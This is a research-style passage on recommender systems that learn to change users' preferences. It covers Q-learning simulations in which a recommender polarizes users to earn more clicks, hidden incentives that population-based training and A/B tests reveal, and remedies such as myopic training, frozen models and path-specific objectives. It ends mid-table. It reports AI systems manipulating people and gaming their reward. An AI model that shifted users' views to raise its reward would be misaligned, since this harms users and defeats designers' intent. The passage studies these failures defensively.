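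The recommender's only inputs were how many posts from each source it had shown the user and how many of those the user had clicked on. They didn't include the backlash or the users' politics. The recommender learned by Q-learning, which estimates by repeated trial how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. The researchers used the simple form, without a neural network, because it is proven to converge on the best policy.

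They then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each user. With the two left-wing users, it showed mainly centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their political leanings. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. For the rest of the session it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users had become more eager to click on. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped.

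The recommender showed the centrist posts that matched her initial preferences. The researchers had given her no backlash effect, so provoking her would not have increased the recommender's reward. The recommender used the same three-stage strategy on four new users who were not in its training, two of them more extreme than any of the original five.

This is good evidence that a learner can discover such a strategy from clicks alone, without any instruction to polarize people. It is weaker evidence about real platforms, because the researchers built in the backlash that makes the strategy work. They based the backlash on studies of people who saw opposing views on social media, but they say their version is greatly simplified.

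The simulated users also can't leave. A real person who saw ten posts in a row that she disliked might close the app. Suppose the user in the worked example has a 10% chance of leaving after each post she doesn't click on. Over 30 steps, showing only favoured posts would then get about 5.6 clicks, and starting with ten opposing posts would get about 4.8. Trying to change her would no longer increase clicks, because she would probably leave before the system could benefit.

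Tampering also earned little extra reward in the simulation. A crude recommender that chose sources at random for the first ten steps, then stuck with whichever had the highest click rate, earned similar rewards. However, about a third of its early posts to partisan users would have come from the opposing side, so it also benefited from some accidental backlash.

Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because their recommender learned to tamper each time they retrained it, even though a safer policy would have done about as well. That is a fair concern about a learner that always finds the best policy, however small its advantage, but a system that learns from noisy logs might not detect such a small advantage. The researchers acknowledge the need to repeat the experiment with the neural networks that real platforms use.

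### Shortening the horizon

The simplest remedy is to train the system only on immediate rewards. In the worked example, this myopic system compares 0.4 with 0.1 and shows the favoured post every time. A short horizon also limits what a system can discover. Carroll and colleagues point out that if a form of influence takes ten steps, a system trained on fewer than ten can't carry it out during training.

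But an action that changes the user can also be rewarded immediately. Suppose a clickbait post has a 0.6 chance of a click and an ordinary post has a 0.4 chance. The clickbait disappoints the user, and for the next five posts she clicks with probability 0.2 instead of 0.4. A myopic system chooses the clickbait, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. Over all six posts, though, starting with clickbait gets an expected 0.6 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.6 clicks, while starting with an ordinary post gets 6 × 0.4 = 2.4. A longer horizon removes the incentive here, and Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

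Engineers might look for a horizon between the two, long enough to discourage clickbait but too short to reward polarization. In these examples, anything from 6 to 19 steps would work. But if five opposing posts were enough to change the user, training would start to reward polarization at 10 steps instead of 20. The safe range differs between users and kinds of influence, and some combinations may have no safe range. Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the horizon can't be relied on to remove every incentive to influence people.

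Myopic training also gives up benefits, such as showing a milder post that keeps a user around for two more posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a compromise in which a myopic model represents the user's interests, while models with longer horizons represent other groups, such as creators. This would help only if changing users did not increase the other models' reward. A creator's long-term success depends on what the audience wants, so a model trained to promote that success could still have an incentive to change users.

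### Scoring against a frozen model

Another approach, proposed by Everitt and colleagues, keeps the long horizon but rewards the system for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. A separate model predicts the clicks from the preferences the user had before the system influenced her. Her preferences may still change, but the change no longer affects the reward.

In the worked example, the frozen model keeps predicting 0.4 for favoured posts and 0.1 for opposing ones. Showing only favoured posts still scores 12 over 30 steps. Starting with ten opposing posts scores 1 + 20 × 0.4 = 9, so training gives the system no incentive to provoke her.

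This works only if the model describes the original user, but ordinary click models predict clicks from a person's recent history. If the training data include people who have just seen ten opposing posts, the model will learn that they click on favoured posts 70% of the time. The system can then raise its predicted clicks by giving other users the same history, and the score for changing them goes back up to 15.

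Everitt and colleagues suggest avoiding this by training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if users saw it on its own. An earlier version of their work, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), mentions showing each user only one post. That would keep earlier posts from affecting the data, but one reaction is little evidence of a person's tastes. *Discovering Agents* (2022) observes that companies commonly build such models from past user data instead. The predictions then depend on how people react to recommendations, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

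A frozen model also goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics for her own reasons. She clicks on most of the political posts she sees, but the system keeps showing her very few, because its model still describes her as uninterested.

Carroll and colleagues show that optimizing for the preferences a user had at one time can harm the user. Suppose Bob believes in conspiracy theories when engineers fix the preferences that the system will optimize for. The system's best strategy is to keep showing him conspiracy material, and to win him back if he loses interest. Updating the system's model of his preferences from time to time might not help, because if the system has kept his views from changing, he may go on expressing the same preferences.

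Scoring a system by someone's initial preferences doesn't guarantee that it will leave those preferences unchanged. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant scored by that ambition encourages him to become a poet, and he comes to dislike the life. The change in his feelings doesn't raise the assistant's score, but the highest-scoring strategy causes it.

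### Giving no credit for changed preferences

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more flexible version of the frozen model. It divides the system's environment into two parts. The first contains things that designers are happy for the system to influence, such as a user's loyalty to a service that recommends well. The second, called delicate state, contains things that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, including users' preferences.

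A path-specific objective counts the reward that a recommendation earns through the first part and leaves out whatever it earns by changing the delicate part. To calculate it, engineers choose a default action ā and estimate how the user's preferences Z would develop if the system took it. They then score each possible action a as follows:

score(a) = E[total reward if the system does a, but Z develops as it would under ā]

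Suppose that, under a neutral default policy, the user's click rate for favoured posts would have risen from 0.4 to 0.5 after ten steps. Showing only favoured posts then scores 10 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.5 = 14. Starting with ten opposing posts scores 1 + 20 × 0.5 = 11. The objective counts only the change that would have happened without the system's influence.

To estimate how a user's preferences would develop by default, engineers can simulate a trusted policy, assume a rule for how preferences usually change, or hold preferences at their present values, as the frozen model does. If engineers update those values before each decision, the system can respond to changes in the user without an incentive to cause them.

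Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and a shortcut earns 10, but a person is blocking the shortcut. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the shortcut. An agent trained on the path-specific objective goes the long way, because it gets no credit for moving the person. If the person falls in by accident, however, it will take the shortcut. Likewise, a recommender trained this way would show more politics to someone who had become interested in it, whether by herself or because its own recommendations had accidentally made her interested.

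The method needs much more information than an ordinary click model. Engineers have to specify the variables and how they affect each other, and observe at least some of the user's state of mind. Even unlimited A/B tests wouldn't let them calculate the score over several steps, because the score is defined for a situation that never happens, in which the user sees one set of posts while her preferences develop as though she had seen another. Engineers must therefore rely on a simulation or on further assumptions.

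Designers also have to make a moral decision about what counts as delicate. If all preferences count, the system is not rewarded for introducing a listener to jazz or preparing a beginner for advanced chess. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for people whose preferences change, including immediate reward and scoring by initial preferences. Each either allowed influence that people might not want or was so cautious that in many cases the best policy was to do nothing.

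### Change without an incentive

All three remedies concern what a system gains from changing people, and none directly limits how much people change. Suppose that in the worked example each favoured post, instead of provoking a backlash, made the user 0.01 more likely to click on the next one. A myopic system would show her favoured posts because they earn more clicks now, and after 30 of them her click rate would have risen from 0.4 to 0.7. She would end up where the polarizing strategy would have taken her. A system scored against a frozen model would show her the same posts, with the same result.

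Farquhar and colleagues found this kind of drift when they tested their method in a simulation by Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. The path-specific objective slowed the drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. But it didn't stop the drift, which occurred somewhat even when recommendations were random. More accurate recommenders sped up the drift because they showed people the same topics more often.

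The method therefore makes people safer only if their preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. They compare stable preferences to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right places but not if they fumble with it at random. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them from many directions.

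They also describe how this could fail. The posts that a user finds most interesting, given her present views, might also be the ones that radicalize her. A system that only tried to interest her would then choose the same posts as one trying to radicalize her. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* makes the general point that an incentive to control one variable can lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control another. For example, a recommender might be allowed to build loyalty but have no incentive to change anyone's politics. If angry posts build loyalty, it will show them, and its users' politics may change anyway.

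Farquhar and colleagues doubt anyone can prove that preferences are stable. One harmful example is enough to show that they aren't, but evidence that they are has to come from observing people and will always be a matter of degree. Designers who want to limit accidental changes therefore have to measure how preferences change, regardless of which incentives they have removed. They can then, for instance, penalize unwanted changes.

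## How a change of training method can expose a hidden incentive

Training a recommender only on immediate rewards is supposed to stop it from changing its users to earn more reward later. Krueger and colleagues found that this safeguard can fail even when the reward and discount factor stay the same. In their experiments, learners trained on immediate results began to sacrifice present performance for later gains when a second procedure chose which learners to keep. Companies also choose which versions of a recommender to keep, so the result may apply to recommenders too.

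### Present, revealed and pursued

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would improve its score. A training method reveals the incentive if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn the behaviour more often than by chance; otherwise the incentive stays hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

Suppose some readers of a news app are harder to predict than others. A system scored on accuracy would do better if those readers left, so there is an incentive to drive them away. Training that considers only the current prediction hides this incentive. A procedure that compares systems after some readers have left may reveal it, though the system still might not pursue it.

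Causal influence diagrams help determine whether an incentive is present. Whether a learner acts on it also depends on the learning method, which engineers may change for unrelated reasons, such as speed.

In a complicated system, it is hard to tell whether an incentive is hidden, because bad luck or too little training can also keep a learner from pursuing a revealed incentive. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these tasks unit tests, a programmers' term for small checks on one piece of code. A learner fails a test if it improves its score by changing future conditions instead of doing the task as intended.

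### A wrong guess that makes the next one easier

In the prediction test, the learner guesses two numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step, with no information to base the guesses on. Both numbers vary randomly around 0. The variance of y₂ is always 1, while the variance of y₁ is σ² in one state and 0 in the other. The learner is scored on squared error, so the best guess for both numbers is 0.

However, a guess above 0.5 for y₂ puts the next step in the state where y₁ is always 0. Guessing just over 0.5 raises the expected squared error on y₂ from 1 to about 1.25, but removes an error of σ² on the next y₁. If σ² is 1, a learner that always guesses 0 has a total error of 2 per step, and one that always guesses just over 0.5 for y₂ has a total error of about 1.25. Guessing too high lowers the total error whenever σ² is more than about 0.25.

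Ordinary training doesn't find this strategy. It adjusts each guess to reduce the current error, which for y₂ always means moving the guess towards 0. The strategy's benefit comes one step later, on the other number, and the training doesn't connect that benefit to the guess that caused it.

### A game against one's past self

The reinforcement learning test is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray. Here the agent plays against its own previous move, which it can't observe. Its rewards are:

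| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always defects therefore earns −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperation is the better strategy for any discount factor above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so a myopic agent should defect, and an agent that defects passes the test.

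An agent fails this test if it cooperates, because cooperation in this game means accepting less reward now to create better conditions later. A recommender does the same when it shows a user posts she dislikes because they will make her click more eagerly on others.

### Copying the best learners

With ordinary training, learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method for finding good training settings. Its inner loop trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, an outer loop replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%. It also randomly changes the settings, here the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves a learner's parameters.

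The outer loop copies the learned parameters as well as the settings, so it can select directly for a behaviour. Many learners now failed the tests. Failure was more common in large populations, which are more likely to include an unusually cooperative agent. It was also more common when the intervals between copying were short, because the outer loop then had more chances to copy such an agent.

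The outer loop used only the score on the last step of each interval, but surprisingly it favoured cooperation, which lowers the reward on the step where it happens. It did so because an agent's reward also depends on what it did on the previous step. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it earns 0, while a habitual defector earns −1/2. The inner loop still pushes every agent towards defecting, but the outer loop keeps replacing the habitual defectors.

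An example adapted from the paper's appendix shows why defectors don't take over. Suppose five agents all cooperate, and the outer loop replaces the worst agent with a copy of the best after every step. One agent switches to defecting and earns 1/2, the most of the five, so the outer loop copies it. On the next step the copy earns 1/2, but the original earns −1/2. One step later both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators earn 0, so the outer loop starts replacing the defectors with copies of cooperators.

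An outer loop can also reveal the incentive by counting rewards over a longer period. To test this separately, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the total reward over each interval. This loop produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

### Cooperation without an outer loop

Some Q-learning agents failed the game even without an outer loop. Their discount factor was 0, so they estimated only the average immediate reward of each action. They chose the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and chose at random otherwise. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. In another set of 30 runs, ten agents mostly cooperated.

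If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn an average of 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would learn to defect. But an agent that tends to repeat its previous move mostly earns −1/2 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates. If it tries defecting after a run of cooperation, it earns 1/2 and its estimate of the value of defecting rises. Once that estimate is high enough for the agent to switch to defecting, repeated defection earns −1/2 per step and brings the estimate back down. In the failed runs, the estimates for defecting and cooperating stayed almost equal, at about −0.07.

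This result is fragile. The researchers started the agent with a cooperative previous move and an artificial memory of defecting twice in a row for a reward of −1/2. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that Q-learning can behave non-myopically even with a discount factor of 0, but not that it often does. This matters for methods like *MONA* (2025), which uses myopic training to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. Engineers who rely on such a method also need to check the learning algorithm and any procedure that selects among the trained systems.

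### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also tried population-based training on a simulated news service, the one Farquhar and colleagues later used. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender puts an article in the top position, and the reader clicks on an article according to her interests. Readers of her type then become more interested in the top article's topic. How often they visit in future depends on how much that article interested them. The recommendations therefore change both the readers' interests and the mix of readers.

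The recommender was a small neural network trained by supervised learning to predict which article a reader would click. Each trial had 20 learners with their own readers. The researchers ran 20 trials, each with and without the outer loop, which replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. The loop didn't adjust any settings, so any difference between the runs with and without it came from the copying.

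The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster, and the interests changed more overall. A single type of reader typically came to dominate the audience after a few hundred steps.

More accurate recommenders might change readers more whichever way they are trained, so the researchers compared the two training methods at equal accuracy. Readers changed more under the outer loop than under ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. At low accuracy, they changed less. The researchers infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

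This comparison doesn't fully separate cause from effect, because readers who have become more alike are easier to predict. High accuracy may therefore be a result of the change as well as a cause. Some change in readers is also built into the simulation, so the results show only that selection can increase that change, not how large the increase would be on a real service.

### Moving learners between environments

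As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each step. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner returns to the same copy in that time. An agent that cooperates in the game then gives up 1/2, and the next agent to use that copy gains 1. Because that next agent is a competitor, the outer loop no longer favours cooperation.

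Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In all 30 runs, context swapping also stopped Q-learning agents from mostly cooperating.

In the news simulation, moving recommenders between copies of the simulation made no clear difference to how fast or how far readers changed under population-based training. Without that outer loop, it mainly made the recommenders learn less well. All the copies start with the same readers, but they become different as the recommenders influence those readers. A recommender's predictions may therefore no longer fit the readers after it moves to another copy.

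### A/B tests as an outer loop

Repeated A/B tests can act as an outer loop too. A company that launches the versions with the best retention will tend to choose versions that change users so that they return more often during the test, even if training rewarded only immediate clicks. This is an inference from simulations, and nobody has publicly shown that it happens on a real platform.

Researchers at technology companies treat launches as a form of optimization. In *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation*, Ting and Hung (2025) model a company's series of launches as stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, with each launch as a noisy step. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) study rules for choosing the winner of a test at Netflix, where the ultimate measure might be long-term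 retention or revenue. Using 123 past tests, they estimated that a new rule would increase the total gain in Netflix's main metric by 33%, and Netflix adopted it.

Some of this selection is automatic. *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (2019) describes a search that tuned 10 to 20 settings of a recommender with only 40 to 50 live observations. One of Wang and colleagues' AI agents at YouTube ranks candidates daily by expected live performance and stops testing those that fall out of the top group. *AutoLR* (2026) lists related systems at Google and Meta. People can still block a harmful version, and *AgentX* (2026) requires human review before a live test, but reviewers can only object to effects they notice.

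A/B tests probably select for changes in users less strongly than population-based training does. A company usually selects a design or a reward formula, not a fixed set of learned parameters, and the model keeps learning after launch. Both test groups also start with similar users, whom the old version has already influenced, so a new version benefits only from changes it causes before the test ends. In the game, one step was enough for selection because each agent's situation already reflected its own past actions.

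### How long tests last and whom they count

Tests typically last between three days and three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report based on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its limit exponentially, a one-week test captures about 15% of it, a two-week test 28% and a three-month test 88%. Similarly, population-based training favours settings with quick gains because it can't assess anything beyond the interval between its evaluations, according to *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025).

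A short test can still select for long-run results if early effects predict later ones. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that conclusions from 14 days of Netflix data agreed with those from day 63 about 95% of the time. But the early data identified only 65–79% of the versions that the later results would have favoured. Teams can also optimize for the early measure itself. One expert at the workshop warned that a team could raise activity on day 7 by sending notifications every seven days, which might break the link between early and later activity.

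Most of the experts thought that effects rarely change direction over time, but some known exceptions suggest that longer tests can favour better content. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed quality signals, including one against clickbait, from some users' feeds. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. Selecting on long-run results may therefore discourage clickbait, as a longer training horizon can.

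A test's result also depends on which users it counts. When the news app in the earlier example lost 300 moderate readers, its click rate rose, but total clicks fell from 200 to 170 per round of stories. A company that measures clicks per active reader would prefer the version that drove people away, while one that counts everyone assigned to the test would reject it. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short tests often over-represent very active users and can miss people who don't visit during the test. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) adds that a version can win a test by helping one group a lot while causing small losses in another, then do worse in the long run.

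### Finding out whether a version changed its users

As with the sleep reminders, higher retention may mean that a version changed people, or only that it gave them a better feed. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google researchers separated the two by giving both groups the same version after an A/B test and measuring any remaining difference.

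To follow such changes during a test, they also gave the new version to a group they redrew at random every day. Its members had mostly used the old version, so comparing them with people who had used the new one throughout showed the effect of longer exposure. Daily redrawing works like context swapping, because a version judged on such a group gets little credit for changing its users.

Google's studies usually lasted about three months and found that people became more or less willing to click on ads depending on the quality of the ads they had seen. Google used this evidence to change how it ranked ads and to cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years. So at least one company has deliberately chosen between versions partly by how they changed users' behaviour. The studies covered search ads, though, not the preferences or opinions that a feed might affect.

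Similar follow-ups for recommenders could test the inference. The best evidence would come from tests that lasted several months, kept the same people in each group and counted those who left. Suppose two versions had equal engagement at first, but one later kept more of its users, and both groups were then given the same feed. A lasting difference in the groups' behaviour would support the inference, while differences that disappeared immediately across many such tests would weaken it. A week-long test that found no difference would be weak evidence either way, because slow changes might not have appeared yet.

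Little public evidence of this kind exists. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the versions their agents selected changed users' preferences. Sigerson and colleagues note that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce, and that companies tend to reserve long tests for their most important changes. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tests a year. They could learn a lot by adding a few weeks with identical feeds to a random sample of these tests.

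## Predicting preference changes and deciding which are unwanted

Designers who want to limit accidental changes in their users need to forecast how a recommender will change people, ideally before launch, and decide which changes are unwanted. Carroll and colleagues proposed a method for both in 2022. More data could improve the forecasts, but deciding which changes are unwanted is much harder. In 2024, Carroll and a partly different group of colleagues compared eight rules for making that decision and found faults in all of them.

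### Why engagement puts no value on a change

In the 2022 model, a list of numbers u describes what a user likes at a given moment, and a list x describes an item in the same terms. Multiplying the lists together (x·u) gives the item's value to her. In the experiment this ranges from 1 for a perfect match, through 0 for something irrelevant, to −1 for the opposite of what she likes. Her engagement is the sum over everything she chooses:

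engagement = x₁·u₁ + x₂·u₂ + x₃·u₃ + …

Each term compares an item only with the user's preferences at that moment, so the total doesn't measure whether her preferences have changed. A user who watches ten cycling videos, each matching her tastes at 0.8, adds 8 points. A user who starts out liking cycling and ends up liking online gambling also adds 8 points if she watches ten items that match her tastes equally well at each step.

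A change in preferences therefore affects the total only by making later items match better or worse, and the change itself is valued at zero. Carroll and colleagues argue that it should not be zero, even if nobody knows what the value should be.

### Inferring preferences from choices

Logs show what a user saw and chose, but not what she likes. To infer her preferences, the method assumes a rule for how people choose, which economists call the conditional logit model:

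P(she chooses x) ∝ share of x in the feed × e^(β x·u)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliably she picks what she likes. At β = 0 her preferences don't affect what she picks.

Suppose a feed is half politics and half sport, and a user likes one of them (a match of 1) and doesn't care about the other (a match of 0). With β = 1, she picks her favourite 73% of the time. Engineers who started with no idea which she preferred could be 73% confident that she preferred politics after one click on it, and 88% confident after two. If the feed were 90% politics, one click would make them only 56% confident, because a sports fan would usually click on politics too. The method therefore gives less weight to choices that the feed made likely.

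To learn how preferences change, engineers next train a neural network that takes everything a user has seen and chosen so far and outputs probabilities for what she likes now. The choice rule converts these into predictions of her next choice, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit what users chose. The network learns from logs how exposure changes people, whereas researchers wrote those rules by hand in the simulations of polarization and feedback loops described earlier.

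Engineers can then test a recommender that no user has seen. They start with a user's real history, let the new recommender choose a feed, sample the user's choice from the network's predictions, add both to the history, and repeat. Averaging many of these simulations shows how preferences across the whole population would probably change.

Earlier recommenders have already influenced these users, so a forecast that starts from today could miss past changes. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained two more networks. One uses a user's later choices to estimate her initial preferences, and the other predicts how those preferences would have changed with a different recommender. These predictions were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary forecasts.

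### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues list a few preference changes that they consider fairly harmless, called safe shifts, and measure how far other changes depart from them, rather than defining bad changes directly. In the simplest safe shift, preferences stay at their initial value u₀.

They also propose "natural preference shifts", meaning the preferences a user would develop if recommendations were random, written here as uʳ. Ideally, they would know how her preferences would develop if she could take in all the available content and choose freely from it. Nobody can take in that much, so they approximate this with random recommendations, which at least remove the recommender's influence over what she sees.

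The distance between the user's actual preferences and a safe shift is:

distance = Σ (x·u − x·u_safe)

Here x is what she chose while using the recommender being tested. A video that scores 0.9 by her present preferences but 0.2 by her initial ones adds 0.7 to the distance. The distance is therefore the part of her engagement that depends on her preferences having changed.

The penalized objective subtracts both distances from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂. Collecting the terms gives:

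Σ [(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) x·u + ν₁ x·u₀ + ν₂ x·uʳ]

The experiment weighted all three parts equally, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third. Training then rewards items that would appeal to the user as she is, as she was at the start, and as she would have become with a random feed. The last part works much like a path-specific objective with a random feed as the default.

### A simulation built so that changing users pays

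Carroll and colleagues tested their methods on simulated users, because checking an estimate of someone's preferences requires knowing the true ones. They represented preferences and items as directions on a circle. Users' preferences began near 130° and gradually moved towards ones that their expected future feed would satisfy better, an idea adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their tastes.

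The researchers deliberately built the environment so that a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users' preferences. They let β vary around the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. In the feed of politics and sport, a user with β = 4 would pick her favourite 98% of the time, compared with 73% at β = 1. A recommender therefore gets more engagement from users near 270°, because they more reliably choose what they like.

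With random recommendations, users mostly drifted towards the nearer peak at 80°. Long-horizon training, with a discount factor of 0.99, moved them to 270° instead, and myopic training pushed them in the same direction less strongly. An item that perfectly suits someone at 270° is worth about −0.77 to someone at 130°, so many users ended up choosing things they would originally have disliked.

The table gives average scores over 1,000 simulated sessions. The combined measure is the sum of the three rows above it, apart from rounding.

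| Items scored by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined measure | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, long-horizon training scored higher than myopic training on engagement (7.49 versus 5.71) but lower on the combined measure (6.33 versus 9.69). With the penalty, long-horizon training's engagement score fell to 5.28, while its combined score rose to 16.05.

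The researchers trained the penalized policies to maximize the same measure that they used to judge them, so the score of 16.05 shows that the training worked, but not that the measure captures what is good for people. Carroll and colleagues also call the loss of engagement slight, but 5.28 is about 30% below 7.49, which is a large drop for companies that celebrate gains of a fraction of a percent. Compared with the ordinary myopic policy, the loss is about 8%.

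These results come from training and scoring the policies with the simulated users' true preferences, which no company could know, so the researchers repeated the test using the learned network, trained on 7,500 histories of ten choices each. A penalized policy trained entirely on the network's simulated users scored 15.52 with the original simulated users, almost as high as before.

The network's estimates were less reliable for unpenalized training. It gave the unpenalized long-horizon policy 7.17 on the combined measure, more than twice the true score of 3.36, though its estimate for the penalized policy was still higher. This may have happened because the unpenalized policy moved users into states that the logs hardly covered. If so, the forecasts would be least reliable for the recommenders that change people most.

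### What the method assumes about people

The forecasts depend on the assumed choice rule. If a user picks politics over sport 73% of the time, her clicks fit two explanations equally well. She might strongly prefer politics but choose carelessly (β = 1, with a difference of 1 between the two matches), or she might only mildly prefer it but choose carefully (β = 4, with a difference of 0.25).

Carroll and colleagues reply that some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable, because nobody can observe preferences directly. In the simulation, a moderately wrong choice rule did little harm. Less accurate rules also predicted users' choices less well, so a company could compare several rules on its own logs. But that comparison can't distinguish between rules that predict the same choices.

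The rule treats whatever people choose as what they like at that moment. If a click comes from the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the method counts the impulse as a preference and may then protect it from change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their "preferences" describe momentary behaviour and don't capture long-term wishes. Their simulated users also have to pick something from every feed, while real users can close the app.

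A random feed is a doubtful baseline for how people's preferences would change naturally. Most people would soon abandon it, and its effect on those who stayed would depend on what creators had posted. If creators had already learned from the ranking to make ragebait, the feed would contain plenty of it. A random feed also leaves out the friends, jobs and illnesses that change people outside the app.

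The penalty can also keep people's preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want this, and that rewarding only a match with initial preferences would encourage it. Their results show some of this problem even with all three parts included. Under the penalized long-horizon policy, the items users chose scored 6.21 by their initial preferences but only 5.28 by their present ones, so the feed suited their old tastes better than their current ones.

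### What real data could add

*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides logs that could replace some of these assumptions with measurements. For about two weeks, Kuaishou occasionally replaced one video in a recommended list with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583, without users knowing. The data cover 27,285 people and nearly 1.2 million showings of random videos, and record twelve kinds of reaction to each, such as likes, dislikes and viewing time.

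Reactions to random videos are useful because the recommender didn't pick those videos to suit the person. If a company showed similar random samples to the same users every few months, it could see whether their reactions had changed. This would help explain results like the extra viewing Luo and colleagues found after the sleep reminders, which could have come from better recommendations or from changes in the users. Engineers could also check a network's forecasts against these reactions.

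The logs can't show how people's preferences would change if their whole feed were random, because each person saw an average of only 43 random videos, compared with almost 12,000 ordinary recommendations in a month. Reactions to the random videos therefore measure the tastes of people whose feeds were otherwise normal. The random videos were also shown for only two weeks, which is too short to follow slow changes. Because 43 reactions reveal little about any one person, researchers would have to pool data from many users.

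Surveys can measure preference change without relying on clicks. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks, mainly to build a test of whether AI assistants keep up with users' changing preferences. In seven surveys, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as spicy food, crowded places and competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. Each time, they also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again at the next survey. The full dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

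In 17.5% of the 470 planned events that went ahead and had complete ratings, between two and five of the six preferences changed by at least three points, and these changes averaged 3.64 points. So fairly large changes in what people say they like can happen within two weeks, and a system that penalized every departure from initial preferences would often penalize changes that came from people's own lives.

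Ratings like these could provide a more realistic baseline than a random feed. Participants also forecast their own future ratings and explained why some forecasts had been wrong. A company could use similar questions to find out which changes surprised people.

The study didn't record what recommenders showed the participants, so it can't separate the effects of life events from those of feeds. Some ratings may have changed only because people fill in surveys inconsistently. Data on planned events that fell through could help researchers estimate how often this happens. The participants were also unusual. Almost all were aged 18 to 39, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

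### When the person judging also changes

Even with perfect forecasts of how preferences will change, someone must still decide which changes to prevent. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of people whose moral judgements shifted between sessions, some participants considered fewer features of each case in later sessions. An AI system should probably follow their earlier judgements if they had stopped thinking carefully, but their later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them.

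Carroll and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem. Reinforcement learning normally uses a single reward function, but they use a family of functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she judges what happens. An action can change θ as well as the outside world. They call this model a dynamic reward Markov decision process, after the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task.

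If one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, designers can choose it. Otherwise the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and designers have to decide whose judgement counts.

One of their examples concerns a woman called Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energized, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energized, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired. Over ten decisions, the totals are:

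| Who judges | Always nudge | Never nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | −1,000 | 100 |
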